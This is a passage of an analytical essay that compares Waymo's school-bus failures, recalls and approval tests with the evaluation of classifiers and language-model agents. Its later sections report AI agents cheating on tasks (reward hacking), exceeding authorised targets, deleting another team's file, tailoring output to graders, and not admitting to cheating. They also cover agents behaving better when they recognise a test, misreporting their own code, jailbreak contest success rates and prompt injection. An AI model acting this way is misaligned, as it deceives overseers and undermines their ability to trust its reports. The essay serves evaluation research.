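By 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reports that five of them came after Waymo told the district, on 5 November, that the new software was in place. Those five are weak evidence against the new software, since some cars didn't receive it until 17 November. But CBS News (2025) reported another citation by 1 December, and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* put the total at 24 by mid-January. The district asked Waymo to stop driving when children use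 the buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it considered the new software sufficient.

One of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes, reconstructed it from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

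### A majority after the fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The query will examine what caused the later incidents and whether the remedy was adequate, but it isn't a finding that the remedy failed. NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

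The fix may have helped even though most of the illegal passes came after it, because the period after it is much longer. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months. Suppose the fleet made 20 illegal passes in those two months and 30 in the next ten. Then 60% would have come after the fix, although the monthly rate had fallen from ten to three. Growth in the fleet would also add incidents even if each car had improved. But a fix that worked completely should have left no incidents with the original cause.

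Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had "received no citations since March". That is some evidence of improvement, but citations are an incomplete count, because someone has to record the pass, identify the car and issue the ticket. NHTSA counts incidents whether or not anyone was fined. Most schools also close for part of the summer, which leaves fewer school buses to pass.

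Waymo also believes its cars behave better around school buses than people do, as its chief safety officer said in January (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026). This may be true, since five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January weren't Waymo's. Showing it would require the rate of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus, both for Waymo and for human drivers on similar roads. Waymo reviewed human rates before it decided on the recall, but the recall filing doesn't give them.

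### Why the crash rate didn't change

An illegal pass affects Waymo's injury rate only if somebody gets hurt. In Austin, Waymo's published rate implies about 11 injury crashes in 21 million miles through June 2026. The school district counted more than twice that many illegal passes in about five months, and none of them is among those crashes.

Even a large number of illegal passes might not show up in the crash rate. If one illegal pass in 10,000 injured a child, a thousand passes would add an expected 0.1 injury crashes to a total of about 183, and the published rate would stay at 0.67 per million miles. Finding the fault from the crash record would mean waiting for a child to be hurt, and probably for several more to be hurt before the change could be distinguished from chance.

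The illegal passes don't make the crash rate wrong, because it measures harm that has happened and they had caused none. But the law requires drivers to wait because a child hidden by the bus may step out from in front of it. In one of the Austin incidents, the car drove on while a student was crossing. An illegal pass that hits nobody is therefore evidence of danger, just as a short time to collision is. A safety record that leaves out such passes won't show this danger until one of them causes harm.

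Waymo found the cause in October, after its engineers noticed that its cars were more often passing school buses with extended stop arms and looked into those events. A company can collect such evidence quickly from its fleet if it counts violations as well as crashes.

A test built for this situation could have found the fault before release, but only if the tester kept the bus there with its arm out long enough for the software to treat the bus as an obstruction. A test that checked only for collisions would have passed the car. So would one that ended when the car stopped, because the mistake came afterwards. For the January incident, the test would also have had to include the remote assistant.

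Two other recalls in 2026 concern faults in particular situations. On faster roads, a Waymo car might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Another NHTSA recall notice describes cars that could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. Waymo's main comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so even a serious crash in a freeway construction zone would not have changed the headline figures.

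### What scenario tests predicted

Before Waymo had a long road record, it had to rely mainly on tests. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* reports that the company passed its first million driverless miles in January 2023 with no reported injuries. That proved little by itself, because an average human driver would have a 14% chance of the same result at the current Phoenix benchmark of 1.95 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo therefore presented the million miles alongside reconstructed fatal crashes and tests of collision avoidance.

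Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond to somebody else's mistake.

The first result follows partly from the system's design. Many fatal crashes begin with speeding, drinking or distraction, and a system built to keep to the speed limit would not recreate them. Responding to another driver's mistake is the harder test because the car has to notice the danger and has limited room to act.

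To judge those responses, Waymo compares its system with a model of a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict" (NIEON), a reference driver like those in the responsibility tests described earlier. The model sets a higher standard than the average motorist, who is sometimes tired or looking away. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child at low speed after the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Hit Child Near Elementary School* (2026). The crash rate can include this collision, but only a comparison with a reference driver can help determine whether an attentive person would have stopped in time or should have been driving more slowly.

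The later road record broadly agrees with the reconstructions. Waymo has almost eliminated crashes that involve only its own car, with 2 causing injury where the benchmark predicts 72. Crashes that other drivers can cause have fallen less, because a car waiting at a red light, for example, can do little about a driver who runs into it from behind. Waymo had 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, against 169 for the benchmark.

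The reconstructions and the road record broadly agree, but their matching 82% figures are a coincidence. The reconstruction figure is the share of fatal human crashes that the system avoids in simulation, while the road figure is the difference between two injury crash rates, which includes any new kinds of crash the software causes. If human drivers would have 100 crashes over some distance, a driverless car that avoids 90 of them but causes 8 of its own has 18, a reduction of 82%. A test built entirely from the human crashes would give 90% because it leaves out the 8 new ones.

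Reconstructed crashes, like catalogues of crash types, contain only human mistakes. They gave a fair idea of how the cars would cope with speeding and inattention by other drivers. But people don't stop for a school bus and then drive around it because they have misjudged what the bus will do, so the reconstructions did not reveal that fault in the software's reasoning.

### From a safety case to an approval

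Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new release is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by test results and other evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Each new release has to meet set criteria for the vehicle, its driving behaviour and the company's fleet operations. Waymo does not use its road record to make this decision, but later checks the crashes in that record to see whether the process worked.

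The check gave good results for crashes but exposed a gap for school buses, since the August release had gone through the approval process and still contained the fault. Waymo also validated the November correction before installing it. Until NHTSA finishes its query, outsiders cannot tell whether that validation missed part of the original fault or the later passes of school buses had other causes.

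In the United States, the federal government does not approve a driving system before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and demand a recall afterwards. The European Union requires approval first. Its Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, combines several kinds of evidence:

- a catalogue of traffic scenarios that the system must handle
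- an assessment of the safety concept and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety
- tests on a track and on public roads, with simulation if the manufacturer can show that it is credible
- reports on safety problems once the vehicles are in use

The regulation also gives an example of a target for average risk, one death in 10 million hours of operation. At 25 miles per hour, that is one death in 250 million miles. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 750 million miles on the road without a death to show that its system meets this target. That is almost three times Waymo's total, so manufacturers have to rely on scenarios, audits and simulation to show that a new system is safe enough.

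Approval tests also need a rule for which crashes a car must avoid. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, sets one for a slower vehicle that cuts in and then holds its speed. If the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible early enough, the car has to avoid a collision whenever the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the time to collision that a car needs if it can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and the second allows for a short delay. At a difference of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 metres. The typical cut-in from AuthSim, 7.2 metres ahead at a difference of about 9.6 m/s, is well inside this distance, so a car that failed to avoid it would not break the rule.

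Such a limit makes the test fair, but it covers only the situations regulators have described. Neither a cut-in formula nor a low crash rate would have revealed a car that stops correctly for a school bus and then moves off. To catch faults like this, approval depends on the manufacturer searching for hazards before release, and on monitoring that reports illegal and dangerous behaviour before it leads to a crash.

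## Does the same contrast appear in language models and image classifiers?

Image classifiers and language models show much the same contrast as driving systems. Classifiers that do better on ordinary test images usually also do better on new ones, but a higher score doesn't protect them against images altered to fool them. Language models with similar general scores can differ widely in how often they cheat on a task. They are also harder to test than cars, because people choose how to attack them and because a model may detect that it is being tested.

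### New photographs

An image classifier's benchmark score is the share of test pictures it labels correctly. The score is of little use if it holds only for pictures collected in exactly the same way, so researchers also test classifiers on pictures from elsewhere. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested a wide range of models on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled pictures, and on satellite images, wildlife photographs and artificial images in which the model must identify how an object is positioned. Accuracy on familiar kinds of pictures correlated strongly with accuracy on new ones, across different network designs, training settings, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

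Miller and colleagues suggest an explanation based on data with Gaussian noise. In a simplified version, a classifier adds up clues in the picture and picks one of two labels according to whether the total is above or below zero. If m is the average distance of the total from zero, on the correct side, and s is its standard deviation from picture to picture, the accuracy is Φ(m/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares classifier A, with m/s = 2, and classifier B, with m/s = 1.5.

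| Pictures | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 97.7% | 93.3% |
| New, with twice the noise in every clue | 84.1% | 77.3% |
| New, with twice the noise only in the clues A uses | 84.1% | 93.3% |

When all the visual clues get noisier, both classifiers lose accuracy but stay in the same order. The order changes if the new pictures make only some of the clues less reliable. For example, A might rely on colour and B on shape, and the new camera might record colour badly.

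Miller and colleagues did find weaker correlations in some cases, including some of the artificial distortions in the CIFAR-10-C dataset and a set of tissue images, Camelyon17. A later paper, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024), showed that noisy data combined with "nuisance" features, which are irrelevant to the right answer, can be enough to make the correlation negative. The same can happen when a shortcut in the training data overshadows the more complicated features that determine the answer. WA-JEPA ignored its navigation instruction because of a shortcut of this kind.

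These results justify some trust in an ordinary accuracy score, at least for ranking classifiers on new pictures of a similar kind. They don't show that the error rate stays the same, and a buyer whose pictures differ in some particular way still needs to test for that difference.

### Changes designed to fool a classifier

In 2013 researchers showed that an optimiser can make an accurate classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that people hardly notice. The simplified classifier above shows why high accuracy on ordinary pictures doesn't prevent this.

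A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose each number is a very weak clue, with an average only 0.05 on the correct side of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and the numbers vary independently. The classifier adds them up. The total has an average of 3,072 × 0.05 = 153.6 and a standard deviation of √3,072 = 55.4, so the ratio of the two, m/s, is 2.77 and the accuracy is 99.7%.

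If an attacker shifts every number by 0.1, a tenth of its normal variation, in the wrong direction, each then averages 0.05 on the wrong side and accuracy falls to 0.3%. Random changes of the same size barely affect accuracy because they mostly cancel out.

| Classifier | Ordinary pictures | Random changes of 0.1 | Optimised changes of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 weak clues | 91.7% | 91.6% | 8.3% |
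| 3,072 weak clues | 99.7% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| One strong clue, averaging 1.5 | 93.3% | 93.2% | 91.9% |

The classifier with the highest ordinary accuracy has the lowest accuracy under attack, because the weak clues that improved its ordinary score also gave the attacker more clues to manipulate. Real networks are far more complicated than a sum, but they also combine many weak clues, and a developer who selects models by ordinary accuracy has no reason to avoid those clues.

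Random changes to a picture are comparable to CARLA's random traffic, and optimised changes are comparable to an adversarial search. The results are easier to interpret than simulated crashes. A crash may have been unavoidable, but a person can still label the altered picture correctly, so the mistake is clearly the classifier's. The test can't measure how often the classifier would fail in ordinary use, because random variation would almost never change 3,072 numbers in exactly the wrong directions. The danger therefore depends on whether somebody wants to fool the classifier.

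### Simple sentences that expose basic errors

Targeted tests of language software don't have to be adversarial, or even difficult. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argued that accuracy on held-out examples often overestimates how good a language model is. They borrowed from software engineering the idea of testing one behaviour at a time, and called their method CheckList. The tester fills in a grid with language skills, such as handling negation, on one side and three types of test on the other. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) defines the three types, and the examples here are for a program that rates restaurant reviews as positive or negative:

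| Type of test | What the tester does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Tries many simple examples of one skill | "The soup was not good" should count as negative |
| Invariance | Makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer | Replacing "Leeds" with "Hull" should leave the rating as it was |
| Directional expectation | Makes a change that should affect the answer in a known way | Adding "I won't be going back" should not make the rating more positive |

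Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList on three language tasks and found what they call critical failures in both commercial and leading research models. The team behind a commercial program that judges the sentiment of a text had already tested its model extensively, but found new bugs worth fixing when it used CheckList. In another study, people who worked with language models wrote twice as many tests with CheckList as others did without it, and found almost three times as many bugs.

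The models in these results are now outdated, but simple skills are still worth testing for the same reason as with the CARLA autopilots that managed some difficult merges but drove through red lights.

Invariance tests don't require anyone to know the right answer, because the tester only compares two answers. But a program that rates every review as positive would pass them all, much as Transfuser passed its traffic-light test by never moving, so testers need the other two types as well. Testers also write the sentences themselves, so a 30% failure rate on negation doesn't mean that a program gets 30% of real reviews containing "not" wrong.

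### Safety scores that follow general ability

Developers of language models also publish scores on safety benchmarks, but these may largely measure how capable the model is, a problem that driving scores mostly don't have. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, tested dozens of chat models and safety benchmarks to see how closely each safety score followed the models' general capabilities and the computing power used to train them. Many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability.

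If a safety score rises with general ability, the next model will probably score higher even if its developers did no specific work on safety. They could then present ordinary progress as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with general ability doesn't prove a benchmark is good either. A benchmark that gave out random scores would have a correlation of about zero.

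Nobody seems to have repeated the whole exercise with the models of late 2026, and the chat models of early 2024 are a poor guide to them. The newer evidence concerns particular behaviours of agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser. Much of it is about cheating, or "reward hacking", in which an agent passes the automatic check without doing the job as intended.

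The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, counting any shortcut that went outside the task or broke its rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. With 475 runs per model, each rate is uncertain by about three percentage points, so there is no clear change across the three successive GPT releases. AISI concluded that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, "not just raw capability", as quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

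The next model, GPT-6 Astra, showed a much larger change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when the task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports much closer scores for the two models, 162 and 166, on a general index from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI designed the new test and also trained the model that did well on it, so independent results would be stronger evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 12.6% on the test described earlier and 48% on this one, so such a rate describes a model only on one set of tasks.

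### A general ranking and a cheating ranking

Independent rankings from the end of 2026 allow a more direct comparison. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, combines evaluations of subjects such as science and factual knowledge into an Intelligence Index. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the safety company Gray Swan, ranks 20 models by the share of runs in which their agents cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

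The table lists five leading models that both companies tested, in the order given by Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Intelligence Index | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Highest | 4.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About 62 | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 8.0% to 19.5% (range for Gemini 4 models) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 4.1% |
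| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | 1.1% |

The five models rank differently on general score and cheating rate. GPT-6.2 Sol has the lowest general score and the second-lowest cheating rate. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are tied on cheating, although one leads the index and the other is fourth in this group. The rank correlation between general ability and honesty is close to zero (−0.05), but with only five models, almost any value could arise by chance, as with the four planners in the turning tests.

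These five models are also close together near the top of the index. Across all models, cheating rates vary much more, from 0.8% to 62.8%, and newer models often cheat less. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times as often as its successor, Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, while the Gemini 4 models stayed below 20%. Driving benchmarks similarly separated old designs from new ones better than they ranked the current leaders.

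The company that trained a model seems to matter more to its cheating rate than a few points on the index. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. At the other end, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs. Small differences in the ranking mean little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. That range covers almost the whole gap between Sol's rate and the 8.0% of Gemini 4 Neon, which had the lowest rate of Google's models.

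Cheating is only one safety problem, and a ranking by another can look quite different. Google's newest models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. A buyer who wants an agent to read strangers' emails might therefore prefer a model that cheats more. (Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers, as Faisal notes.)

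### The average returns

Gray Swan's cheating rate began as a targeted test, but it is now an average used to rank agents on a leaderboard. As with the two cars that had equal averages, two agents could both have a rate of 4% even if one cheats every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, while the other cheats occasionally in all of them.

Something close to the first pattern has appeared in practice. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an unfinished benchmark of situations that tempt a model to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, but almost all of the cheating came from two situations, and its rate was near zero in most of the others. Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often. The two models were level in Gray Swan's test, so targeted tests of language models can disagree, as they can in driving.

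Critics also doubt that the least-cheating model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is especially trustworthy. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) warns of reward hacking, saying the model seemed very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. This is one commentator's judgement, not a measured rate, but it is compatible with the 0.8% because a model can tailor an answer to a grader without breaking any rule that Gray Swan's scenarios check.

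General scores can miss particular faults in language models too. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on the Intelligence Index, but Artificial Analysis found that it scored 14 points lower on a test of answering questions about software, where it more often left out key facts.

### When cheating raises the benchmark score

In driving, a crash lowers the score on almost any benchmark. But an agent that cheats successfully can raise its score through a false acceptance, because the oracle checks only whether the agent produced the right answer.

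In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) measured how much cheating raises scores on a cybersecurity benchmark. He ran 22 models on 23 tasks under three different sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs individually. With the standard instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 26.1% once he excluded passes that involved cheating. Some models' scores were up to five times too high, enough to change a ranking.

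Telling the models not to cheat helped only partly. With the strictest instructions, which included a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and some of the instructions increased cheating in four models.

Earlier audits had found far less cheating. One by the US standards agency NIST detected it in 0.3% of the logs from another cybersecurity benchmark. Differences in models, tasks and definitions may explain part of the gap, but the auditors' thoroughness probably matters too. Asking the models cannot replace reading the logs, because in AISI's experiments models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

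### Attacks have no natural frequency

For driving, testers can estimate a crash rate by weighting each dangerous situation by how often cars encounter it. This works because other drivers don't seek out the junctions where a particular car fails. But people who attack a language model search for requests that get past its safeguards, and thousands of people may be using a previously unknown one within days.

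Testers measure such weaknesses by red teaming, which means inviting people to try to make a model misbehave. In a month-long contest in 2025, run with AISI, participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times, according to Gray Swan (2025). That is 3.4% of attempts, but the figure depends on who took part, what they tried and how quickly they gave up on ideas that didn't work. It doesn't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

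The success rate per attack attempt is useful for comparing models that face the same attackers. In a contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, this rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. But a determined attacker will try many times. If each attempt had an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.3%, the chance would be 26% after 100 attempts and 95% after 1,000. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they may need fewer attempts.

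It can therefore make more sense to report how much work an attack takes. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general way round a model's safety rules, and several hours for a later generation of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Every system they tested remained vulnerable. Hours of expert work are a better measure here than a frequency because they don't depend on how many people are attacking. However, the hours vary with the testers' skill, and the protection disappears once somebody publishes a working method.

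Even without an attacker, an agent's cheating rate can change with its surroundings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of the others.

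In networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. With the same model, the overall rate would be about 6% if one agent in ten had such a neighbour, and 23% if half did. A tester who ran each agent alone would miss most of this, much as a tester who drove car B only in a quiet town would learn little about how it drives in a town full of parked lorries. Unlike the car, the agents create the dangerous situation themselves, so exposure can rise quickly while the system is running.

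AI agents also have no good equivalent yet of Waymo's road record. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, including 217 of reward hacking. A language model sorted the reports, and nobody has verified the events. The reports are useful for suggesting tests, but they can't give a failure rate without a count of all the tasks that agents carried out. Waymo's record does give a crash rate, because its injury crashes, about 183 of them, can be divided by the 271 million miles driven.

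### Models that recognise a test

All these rates rest on the assumption that an agent behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. This is increasingly doubtful for language models, because a model may recognise a test and behave better in it. More broadly, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports, based on tests of models before release, that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

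peralice tested whether a model acts differently when it knows it is being tested. In a situation where Fable 5.2 often cheated, peralice added one line at the start of the instructions to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

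The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The added line may also work partly as a reminder to behave well, so it isn't quite the same as a model working out for itself that it is being tested. But the results show how much a test could underestimate cheating. Suppose a model cheats in 34% of the runs it takes for real work and 7% of the runs it suspects are tests. If it suspects a test in 90% of runs, the measured rate is 9.7%. Users who give it the same tasks in a setting it believes is real would see more than three times as much cheating.

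Weighting by exposure can't correct this, because it works only if the chance of failure in a given situation is the same in the test as in use.

Fable 5.2's results were also harder to judge than they looked. The automatic grader marked a few runs as cheating, but when peralice first skimmed them, the model's explanations were so plausible that the grader seemed wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code, in ways that changed what its solution did.
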